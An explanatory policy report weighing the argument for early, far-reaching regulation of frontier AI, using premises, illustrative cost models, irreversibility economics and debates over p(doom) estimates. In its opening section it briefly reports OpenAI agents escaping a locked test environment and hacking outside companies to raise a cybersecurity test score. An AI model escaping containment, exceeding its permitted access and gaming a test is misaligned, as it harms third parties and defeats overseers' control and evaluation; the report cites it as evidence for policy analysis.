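# The "urgent and ambitious" argument for AI regulation and what it presupposes about government readiness

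## The argument and the claims it rests on

Since 2023, researchers, former heads of government and AI companies have argued that governments should regulate advanced artificial intelligence soon, before the worst harms they fear have happened. They call for measures that go well beyond what most countries now have. Some would settle for a legal duty to publish safety tests, others want a public agency that can stop a company from releasing a product, and a few want to ban certain systems outright. "Urgent and ambitious" is a label for all of these arguments, not a quotation from any of them.

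The argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term came into policy debate with *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". A foundation model is one that its developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. The authors wrote "could" because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous, so their definition also covers models that turn out to be harmless. They admitted that it was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, based its *Advanced AI Framework* on computation, which is easier to measure. The proposed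 duties fall on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

In this report, "speculative risk" is a neutral term for a harm that people infer from trends, tests or theory and that has not yet occurred at the scale they fear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That harm is not speculative, because it has already occurred. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months more powerful agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers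 and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. The damage he described is a speculative risk, and much of the dispute is about how far an incident like July's supports a forecast like his.

Government readiness means having the staff, information, legal powers, money and procedures to carry out a particular measure competently. A government can have some of these without the rest, as Anderljung and Korinek (2024) showed in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a follow-up article with the same main title. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including what their safety tests had found. But if the Department of Commerce had learned in this way that a company was about to release a dangerous model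 without adequate safeguards, it was not clear what, if anything, the government could have done. The president has emergency powers, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices, and the Department of Energy can restrict information about weapons of mass destruction, but Congress designed none of these powers for this purpose.

### When to act and how much to do

"Urgent" describes when governments should act, and "ambitious" describes how much they should do. People who think the danger is close usually want strong measures, but a measure can be urgent without being ambitious, or the reverse. A law requiring developers to report serious safety incidents to an agency within 15 days, as Anthropic's framework proposes, is urgent and modest if it takes effect this year. Licensing, where a company needs the government's permission to release a model or even to build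 one, is ambitious but can be introduced later. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might impose burdens out of proportion to the risks of the models that existed then, but they kept it as an option for models that could do large-scale harm.

A 2025 open letter called for a policy that was both urgent and ambitious, a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that would far outstrip human abilities). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, Dean Ball and other critics complained that the letter didn't explain how anyone would implement a moratorium, and Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. A policy can also be neither urgent nor ambitious. Anderljung and Korinek allowed for this if AI progress slows, writing that governments could then become more reactive and respond once more harms have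 materialised.

If-then rules complicate this picture a little. They take effect only when a model reaches a stated trigger, such as a measured capability, so the day the legislature passes a rule can differ from the day it starts to bind. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024, put such rules at the centre of their plan. Strict requirements would apply automatically if AI advanced quickly and relax if it did not. Someone can therefore want such a law passed urgently and accept that it may not bind developers for years. The government's own work can't wait for the trigger, however, because somebody must be able to measure the capability to know whether a model has reached it. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be able to license, restrict and halt exceptionally powerful systems, and wrote that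 governments "should build these capacities now".

Fast-improving models and slow legislatures are reasons to start regulating early, but they support a reporting duty as much as a licensing regime. Urgency alone therefore doesn't justify far-reaching measures, which need further claims to support them.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Severe harm from frontier AI is possible within years.
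2. Governments need years to prepare, so a government that waits for proof may have too little time left.
3. Acting now averts more expected harm than it costs.
4. Governments can carry out the measures competently.

Therefore governments should adopt far-reaching measures soon.

Premise 1 requires only that disaster be a serious possibility, not that it be the most likely outcome. Anderljung and Korinek, for instance, acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about whether the next generation of models would have dangerous capabilities, but judged the likelihood high enough to justify targeted regulation.

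Premise 2 is about lead time, the gap between deciding to build a capacity or pass a rule and having it work. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from a toy to something that changes the world. The technology also spreads in ways that no later law can undo. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to a language model named LLaMA, and within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) on several websites. The premise also has a political version, in which a government that waits will still regulate, but later and more rashly. Anthropic's October 2024 post *The case for targeted regulation* warned that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress and fails to prevent the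 risks.

Premise 3 is a comparison, and it is also where premise 4 tends to drop out of sight. People who weigh the harm averted against the cost usually picture the measure as its drafters intended it: the tests find the dangerous model and the agency blocks it. Call the expected harm that a well-run measure averts B, and its cost C. Now suppose the government runs it well only with probability q, and that a badly run measure averts nothing, costs just as much, and does some extra damage D. Acting then beats not acting only if

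qB − C − (1 − q)D > 0, which is the same as q > (C + D) / (B + D).

With the invented values B = 10, C = 2 and D = 3, the measure is worth 8 if competence is certain. If the chance of competence is one in five, it is worth −2.4, and the government would do better not to act. The break-even chance is 5/13, or about 38 per cent. The danger, the lead time and the merits of the measure on paper are the same in both cases, so the first three premises cannot establish the conclusion by themselves, unless premise 3 already accounts for the government's performance and therefore includes premise 4.

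A larger danger justifies clumsy regulation only if D stays small while B grows. If B is 1,000 instead of 10 and D is unchanged, the break-even chance of competence falls to half a per cent, and someone impressed by the danger could argue that any functioning state can manage that. But Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, gave reasons to doubt that D would stay small. Rules could burden safety research, shallow audits could give false assurance about a dangerous model, and regulators who know much less than the industry could end up serving it. Each of these failures would make the catastrophe more likely, so the damage would grow with the stakes. If D is always half of B, the break-even chance stays at one in three however large the danger. Florence G'sell of the Cyber Policy Center raised the general worry in a report quoted in Down To Earth's *Governments must act on AI risks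 despite uncertainty, warns report*, saying that regulation is urgently needed but "may be counterproductive, if not done well".

Government competence includes knowing what to require. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* points to major uncertainty about what future systems will be able to do and how best to test them, and therefore about which binding duties a British law should contain. It adds that developers know much more than the government does, which complicates enforcement.

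Premises 2 and 4 are in tension. A slow government has more reason to start early, but it is also harder to trust with something elaborate at short notice. Chatham House (2024), the London policy institute, described both failings when it wrote that governments often come to the table on new technology "too late or too poorly staffed to be seen as equals". Both premises can still be true, because a government can be slow to prepare but competent once it has prepared. That defence, however, is a reason to prepare first. Radical optionality, a proposal to spend heavily on government capacity now and hold back restrictive rules until they prove necessary, takes roughly this position.

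### Who has made the argument

Declarations and open letters usually leave the fourth premise unstated, but the two academic papers that did most to set out the argument state it explicitly and raise concerns about it.

Anderljung and colleagues asked for three things in 2023: a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing (registration, reporting, audits and whistleblower protection), and a way to make companies comply, which could range from voluntary certification to licensing. They devoted a subsection to what has to be in place before strict enforcement makes sense. They warned that premature action could lock in bad rules, and that regulators without enough expertise risk capture by the companies they oversee. Governments should therefore prioritize attracting people who understand frontier AI. They wanted a base of standards and expertise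 urgently, but attached conditions to licensing, the ambitious part of their proposal.

Bengio and his 24 co-authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize (Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao). They state premise 3 most compactly: "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". This claim about preparing is much easier to defend than the same claim about restricting, since a government that hires experts for a danger that never comes loses only the money spent on their salaries. But their proposed measures go beyond preparation to include registration of frontier systems, monitoring of supercomputer use, and on-site access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development, all of which would bind companies at once.

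Bengio and colleagues wrote that the institutions they had in mind would need far more funding and talent than almost any existing plan provided, and that it was "unclear if governments can quickly build the immense expertise" that reliable testing demands. They therefore proposed putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system keeps risks within acceptable limits. Anderljung and Korinek recommended the same thing for the riskiest systems, partly because industry has far more technical expertise than the regulator. This reduces the government's work, but under Bengio and colleagues' scheme the government still has to set the risk thresholds, run its own tests, and employ people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one, since without them it would have to take the company's word for it.

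In its October 2024 post, Anthropic asked for less but wanted it sooner. It wrote that governments should act within eighteen months because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". Its main evidence was that the share of problems AI systems could solve on SWE-bench, a test made of real software bugs, had risen from under 2 per cent to 49 per cent in a year. For biological and other weapons, it conceded that the help a model gave beyond ordinary software and internet searches was "still relatively small", though growing rapidly. The measures it proposed were correspondingly light: companies should publish their safety policies and test results, the law should give them some incentive to make those policies good, and the rules should be simple.

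The post contains very little about who in government would read or check any of this. It credits federal agencies with expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity. Its only doubt about the government concerns the speed of legislation, and it treats the states as a backstop if Congress is too slow. Congress had not passed a law of this kind when the eighteen months ended in April 2026, while California, New York and Illinois, by Amodei's account, passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support.

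Another strand of the argument barely uses premise 1. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration issued on 27 March by a group of former presidents and prime ministers and joined by scientists including Bengio, names three urgent areas: peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment. Apart from a sentence on biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, it rests mostly on harms that the signatories say are already happening, such as mass surveillance and data centres' consumption of electricity and water. Civil-society groups had argued similarly in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* that existing evidence of harm was enough to justify mandatory transparency and testing. Starting from present harm makes the case for urgency easier because it requires much less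 prediction, but it does not support premise 4. The Elders dismissed the idea that governments "cannot or should not regulate AI" and declared that governments have the power to change course. Governments do have the legal authority, but they may not have the people, and the declaration contains no plan for finding them.

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei moved from advocating transparency to advocating much stronger regulation. He had held back in 2023 and 2024, he explained, because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules were likely to miss the real dangers. He argued that the risks had now arrived, above all in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview had shown what AI could do. He wanted a regime like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside testing for four risks (cyberattacks, biological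 weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others) and a government power to block models that fail. He called the system that would have to deliver this "a slow and rickety policy apparatus".

Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, is more candid about capacity than the company's 2024 post. It acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist" but still gives developers six months from a law's enactment to engage an outside evaluator. It proposes public money and standards to help evaluators grow, and says that ideally a government agency could do the evaluations itself. One of its options for limiting an agency's power would also reduce the expertise the agency needs, because officials could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an outside evaluation that found significant catastrophic risk,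 and not on their own view of a model's danger. They would still have to judge whether the evaluator was qualified and had had enough time and access.

Other companies have taken similar positions. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both published plans with centralised standards and third-party testing by September 2026, and OpenAI wanted the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's body for testing AI models, to play a central part in new British rules. Some people are reassured when firms ask for rules that would bind them, while others are suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested that such lobbying could be "moat digging", a way to keep smaller competitors out.

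The companies' employees made a more careful request in July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* points out that the 1,224 signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They assumed premise 4 was false for the measure they had in mind and asked governments to start making it true.

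Amodei went further in September and called for slowing frontier AI development. Because laws take time, he wrote, companies should set standards together in the meantime, though some of the coordination he wanted would be legally difficult without government support. By November he had returned to legislation, setting out principles for an AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the essay's five elements as a minimum for any effective law.

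## Deciding before the evidence is complete

A government that declines to regulate frontier AI today can still regulate it later, if it sees the danger in time. Someone who argues for urgency therefore has to show that adopting a rule now is better than adopting the same rule after a warning, as well as better than having no rule.

### Acting now and waiting for a warning

A simple model makes the comparison explicit. It uses six quantities:

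- p, the chance that frontier AI causes severe harm if governments don't regulate it
- L, the loss if that happens
- e, the share of that loss that a well-run rule averts
- q, the chance that the government runs the rule well
- C, the cost of the rule, including the useful AI it prevents
- s, the chance, if the danger is real, that a warning comes early enough to legislate

A government that acts now pays C whatever happens. It averts a loss of eL if the danger is real and it runs the rule well. Compared with never regulating, acting now is worth

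pqeL − C.

A government that waits pays only if the danger is real and a warning comes in time, which has probability ps. Waiting is worth

ps(qeL − C).

Waiting for complete evidence avoids the burden of a rule if the danger isn't real, but society suffers the full loss if the danger is real and the warning comes too late.

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.05, L = 1,000, e = 0.4, C = 10 and q = 0.8. Acting now averts an expected loss of 16 at a cost of 10, so it is worth 6. Waiting is worth 15.5 × s, which makes it the better choice when s is above about 0.39. If a timely warning is as likely as not (s = 0.5), for example, waiting is worth 7.75. So someone can believe in a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, trust the government to run the rule well, and still sensibly prefer to wait.

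A less competent government has more reason to wait. With q = 0.3, acting now is worth −4, because the rule imposes a burden of 10 and averts an expected loss of 6. Acting now breaks even only at q = 0.5. Waiting with s = 0.3 is still worth 1.65, because a government that waits imposes the burden of its clumsy rule only when there is a real disaster to reduce.

The government can also prepare while it waits. Suppose q is again 0.8 and the government spends 1 on a draft bill and on people who can test models, which raises s from 0.3 to 0.6. Waiting is then worth 9.3 − 1 = 8.3, more than acting now or waiting unprepared. But if the preparation raised s only to 0.4, waiting would be worth 5.2, and acting now would still be better.

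A lot therefore depends on s. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, gives a reason to think it is low. Ord's 80 per cent interval for when AI will transform the world runs from 3 to 100 years from now, and he thinks this uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us. By then, only blunt and hurried responses would be possible. He compares ministers who plan around whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

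But a warning such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 can show that a kind of harm is possible without showing when a worse case might come, and that may be enough to pass a law. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues that a slower takeoff would give institutions more notice of problems before they need solutions. Someone who expects slow progress has reason to choose a higher s and usually also a lower p for the next few years.

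The model assumes the government will be as competent later as it is now, although preparation might raise q and panic might lower it. If q falls to 0.5 in an emergency, waiting with s = 0.5 is worth 4.75 instead of 7.75, and acting now is again the better choice. The model also assumes that an early rule works as well as a late one. Legislators who don't yet know what form the harm will take may regulate the wrong thing, and if that cuts e from 0.4 to 0.25, acting now is worth nothing. Finally, the model assumes that warnings are never false and that a badly run rule does no damage beyond its cost, and it ignores other countries.

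Real measures also vary in how much they restrain developers. A reporting requirement restrains them very little but gives officials the developers' test results, which raises s. In the model it counts as preparation, even though it binds companies immediately.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible law

The model also doesn't distinguish between losses a society can recover from and losses it can't. Economists took up this problem in the 1970s, usually with the example of a proposal to develop a wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, also in 1974, showed that a society should be more reluctant to take irreversible actions when it expects to learn more. This result, called the irreversibility effect, holds even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

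Suppose a government can dam a valley this year or next. Building this year earns an extra 1. From next year on, the dam will be worth either 6 more than the wild valley or 5 less, with even odds, and everyone will know which by then. Building now is worth 1 + (6 − 5)/2 = 1.5 on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting gives up the 1 but lets the government build only if the news is good, which is worth 6/2 = 3 on average. If nobody learned anything during the year, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the government should build at once. The information therefore adds 2.5 to the value of waiting. The OECD, in its chapter on the subject, calls this quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The broader term option value covers any gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

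People who want early regulation worry that the release of powerful AI can't be undone. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are on the internet, so to them caution means holding back the technology. Their opponents worry that the law will be hard to undo. Companies hire compliance staff, agencies acquire budgets and defenders, and a legislature that took years to pass a statute may take as long to repeal it. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* gives weight to both the risk that governments lock in poor rules by acting too early and the risk that they miss their chance by acting too late.

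Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, described the same conflict for pollution. If a government ignores the value of waiting, it will too readily adopt policies with sunk costs, such as the scrubbers that a power station must install. It will adopt policies too slowly if it ignores that environmental damage can be permanent. The two errors "work in opposite directions", and which is larger depends on the case. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, reports that the irreversibility of policy, which comes from sunk costs and political inflexibility, often outweighs that of environmental damage. This finding is hard to apply to AI because extinction or a permanent loss of control would be irreversible in a way that few environmental losses are, but most of the harms that AI laws address are much smaller.

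Forgone benefits can be irreversible too. If a rule delays a model that would have helped to find a drug, repealing the rule later does not help the patients who died in the meantime. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, pointed out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Calling a loss irreversible therefore tells us little unless we also know how much a society could recover, how fast and at what expense. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* likewise treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and adds that delay helps only if one expects to decide better later or expects the action itself to become more worthwhile. A law with an expiry date gives up less flexibility than a permanent one, which is a reason to prefer it when both would achieve the same thing.

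The prospect of better science doesn't always favour using less of a product now, even if the product may be toxic. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two hypothetical economies that face the same danger from a substance that accumulates, but only one expects scientists to learn more about it. That economy can adapt once the results are in, which makes it richer on average and so less worried about using the substance today. But because it will react strongly to the findings, its future exposure is harder to predict, and a society that dislikes unpredictability cuts back in advance.

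Which effect is larger depends on the utility function v, which describes how much a society values each level of consumption c. Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures dislike of gambles. Absolute prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how much more people save when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues found that better information justifies more prevention today only if prudence exceeds twice risk aversion. For the standard functions with constant relative risk aversion γ, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Published estimates of γ fall on both sides of 1, ranging from 0.1 to 100.

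In their numerical example with γ = 0.5, better information cut the best level of consumption today from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when the society couldn't undo past exposure. With γ = 2 and no irreversibility, better information raised it. Expecting to know more soon can therefore justify either more or less caution now, depending on preferences that economists have not managed to measure. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, argues that Arrow and Fisher's effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though it too finds exceptions.

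### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applied this reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, the sectors that have switched suffer damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some of them can't switch back. Society can learn about the risk only by waiting, and each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will come.

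The numerical example puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms as well. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. It does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. By Bayes' rule, the 20 per cent chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40.

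The best adoption path is very slow. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 per cent and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. A better technology should take longer to spread because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities, and because a few years' delay sacrifices little compared with such large future gains. Solving the adoption rule with these numbers puts the first switch at around year 18 for the slower-growing technology and around year 9 for the faster-growing one, so the faster one starts earlier but finishes later. When possible damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

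These durations depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters have almost nothing to gain. The planner discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, and with growth of 3.8 per cent, gains in the distant future count for nearly as much as gains today, so the planner has little reason to hurry. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that some early experiments could be worthwhile if people learn about dangers by using the technology, and that faster adoption can be best if governments can prevent misuse directly.

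Private firms in the model switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the harm in each one. A single tax for all sectors works fully only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to the firms in them. If they aren't, a "regulatory sandbox" may do better. Firms in low-risk sectors would choose freely, while the government would keep the technology out of high-risk sectors until the danger looks smaller. All of these policies need a regulator that can tell which sectors are risky. The model assumes that the regulator has this knowledge and never fails, so q is in effect 1.

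The model therefore supports gradual, selective adoption more than strict control of developers. It deals with where people use a technology, whereas most proposals for frontier AI deal with what companies build and release. The choice of instrument is also open to dispute. Gans, in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds that rules applied after the fact, particularly legal liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability lets people use the technology and makes those who cause harm pay for the damage. It deters less when the harm exceeds the company's assets, which is the case that most worries advocates of early action.

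### The precautionary principle

The best-known legal response to incomplete evidence is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proven harm. These rules differ greatly in what they require.

The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where serious damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out only one bad argument for inaction, so a critic of AI regulation could sign the declaration and still object that a licensing regime isn't cost-effective. Anthropic's and Bengio's proposals need at least this form, since legislators who insisted on certainty would not adopt them.

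A cost-benefit form goes further. Under it, governments weigh the expected harm against the cost of preventing it, including what they gain or lose by waiting to learn. The French law of 1995 that Gollier and colleagues quote is similar in that it limits precaution to measures "at an acceptable cost". The model of acting and waiting above is a precautionary principle of this kind. Its weakness is that the word "precaution" adds nothing, since the decision depends entirely on the numbers. Pindyck gives the example of a tipping point, a level of damage beyond which the consequences become near-catastrophic. Not knowing where it lies is a reason to act earlier and more aggressively, but it doesn't determine how aggressively, and he asks whether countries should cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 1930 levels.

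The strict form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this forbids every option, including regulation. Releasing a powerful model might cause a disaster, but withholding it might also cause one if the model would have found a flaw in hospital software before criminals did. Nobody can prove either course safe. The strict form seems to give guidance only because people apply it to the risks of the technology and overlook the risks of doing without it.

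Bengio and colleagues' demand for safety cases resembles the strict form, but it avoids the paralysis because developers only have to keep risks within acceptable limits. The government still has to compare costs and benefits to choose those limits.

A narrower form of the principle, for catastrophes only, also avoids Sunstein's objection. It doesn't forbid everything, because it applies only where one option risks catastrophe and another doesn't. Sunstein has defended a version of it himself. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew its conditions from John Rawls's work on choice under ignorance. The catastrophe must be a realistic possibility, the outcomes must be ones nobody can put reliable probabilities on, and the cautious option must be one people could live with even if it turned out to be unnecessary. Under those conditions, it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is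 least bad.

For AI, the dispute is then about the last condition. If slowing down does nothing worse than reduce economic growth, the narrow principle supports it. But Forethought's researchers, who take the risk of an AI takeover very seriously, think delay carries catastrophic risks too. While the world waits for more advanced AI, it remains exposed to engineered pandemics and to war between great powers, and authoritarian governments may gain more control over the technology. The researchers roughly estimate that the future would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more if AI automated its own research by 2035 than if it did so by 2027, and that 2035 would also be better than 2045. Someone who agrees that a long delay is dangerous can't use the narrow principle to support an indefinite ban, though it might still support a short pause or a test before release.

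There is also a practical worry that people will invoke the principle for their own ends. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, and that governments can misuse precaution for demagogy or protectionism. Andrew Ferguson raises a similar worry when he suggests that AI companies' lobbying could be "moat digging".

### Tiny chances of infinite loss

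Some people try to avoid this weighing by arguing that human extinction would be an infinite loss, or close to one, because it would prevent every life that might have followed. If so, even a tiny chance of extinction would outweigh any finite loss. The argument has the same structure as Pascal's wager, the claim that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal reward is worth more than anything on earth.

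If L is infinite in the model, acting now has infinite value for any p above zero. But waiting also has infinite value for any s above zero, as does a law with a one-in-a-million chance of working, so the model can't rank these options. The obvious fix is to ignore cost and choose the option that most reduces the probability of catastrophe. Acting now reduces it by pqe and waiting by only psqe, so this test favors acting now, however costly the rule is.

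If only the probability of catastrophe matters, however, regulatory failures that raise it must count too. Suppose a badly run rule, such as one that relies on shallow audits, adds d to that probability. Acting now then helps only if pqe > (1 − q)d. If p is one in a million, with e = 0.4 and q = 0.8 as before, the rule does more harm than good when d exceeds 1.6 in a million. Nobody can estimate a side effect that small, so combining a tiny p with an enormous L makes the decision harder.

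The new technology's benefits can also become infinite, so Acemoglu and Lensman had to assume that the discount rate exceeds the growth rate. They also describe a growth model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but carries a small chance of extinction. Whether people should use AI in this model depends heavily on how averse they are to risk and on whether the satisfaction they get from consumption has an upper bound. If it does, a rich society has little to gain from more growth and much to lose from extinction.

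In the model, a small chance of a large finite loss can justify acting now as strongly as a larger chance of a smaller loss. For example, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 500,000 has the same expected loss as a one-in-twenty chance of losing 1,000. Advocates of early action can therefore make their case without assuming an infinite loss, but they need a believable estimate of the probability p.

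### Whether risk estimates can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone has a justified probability for extinction by AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. She can count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. She can deduce it from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid strikes, but nobody has such a theory of AI progress and its control. Or she can offer her own judgement and ask people to trust her record.

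Those judgements vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the group gave figures between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The median forecaster said 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

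A good forecasting record wouldn't settle who is right, because the usual scoring rules barely penalise overestimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Establishing with 95 per cent confidence that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. But underestimates can ruin a score under the first rule, because someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens can never recover. That gives unsure forecasters a reason to aim high. People who fear AI may also be more likely to take up forecasting or AI research.

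Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that the public can't examine an estimate with no method behind it. Officials may also misread the estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom), her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve "techno-optimist" for a figure about a thousand times smaller. They recommend policies that make sense across the range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

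The blogger titotal raises similar doubts about the data in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, observing that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably produce a very low estimate, but that it would apply to today's systems and not to the future ones people fear. This is as much a reason to doubt low estimates of the risk as high ones.

The replies mostly accept that the estimates are poor but deny that governments can do without them. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that putting probabilities on unique events is useful and can inform policy. Hickman discloses working for the forecasting site Metaculus. According to a summary of the post, forecasts about AI progress also let people check who was right, and they complement scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they welcome forecasts of AI milestones,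 which people can soon check against events. Better milestone forecasts would raise s, the chance of a timely warning, even if p remained just as uncertain.

The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) more bluntly accuses the pair of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. The best version of this complaint is that a government that refuses to estimate a probability still acts as if it had an estimate. In the illustrative model, with q = 0.8, acting now beats never acting only if p exceeds about 3.1 per cent, so a government that rules out regulation for good behaves as if p were lower than that.

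A reader who commented on the essay argued that if the probabilities are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone likely to increase the risk, as they claim. The reader added that if policies should do some good when the risk is negligible, they should also do enough when it is high. This seems right. Unreliable estimates undermine any argument for restriction that depends on them, without showing that restriction is a mistake. The political objection still has some force, because anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom has to justify doing so. It has much less force against hiring experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that lower-stakes measures need less justification.

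A second commenter raised a problem that supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case. In the model, p is the chance of harm without regulation, and e is the share of that harm the rule averts. But forecasters usually give one overall probability, which already includes the precautions they expect companies and governments to take. It is also hard to define "no precautions", because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell a better product. So even an accurate published p(doom) is the wrong figure to put into the model.

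In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) agrees that the empirical evidence behind estimates of AI risk is thin, and argues that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, quoted a researcher in his newsletter who suggests starting from the decision and says a probability matters only if it crosses the threshold at which one would choose differently. A government can work out these thresholds first and then check whether experts' estimates fall on both sides of them.

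The table does this for the illustrative model, with q = 0.8, L = 1,000 and the other values as before. The tournament's figures are for extinction, not severe harm without regulation, so the table uses them only to show how wide a range of p a government might face.

| p | Act now | Wait unprepared (s = 0.3) | Spend 1 on preparation, then wait (s = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median forecaster) | −8.8 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
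| 3% (median AI expert) | −0.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 5% (the earlier example) | 6.0 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| 12% (upper quartile of AI experts) | 28.4 | 11.2 | 21.3 |

Preparation is the best choice when p is between about 1 and 7 per cent. Below that range it is not quite worth doing, and above it the government should act now. The government therefore needs to know whether p is 5 or 12 per cent, but not whether it is 2 or 5. The AI experts in the tournament gave estimates both above and below the 7 per cent threshold. Preparing first never loses more than its cost of 1, which makes it the kind of policy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. At 12 per cent, however, it gives up a quarter of what acting now would achieve.

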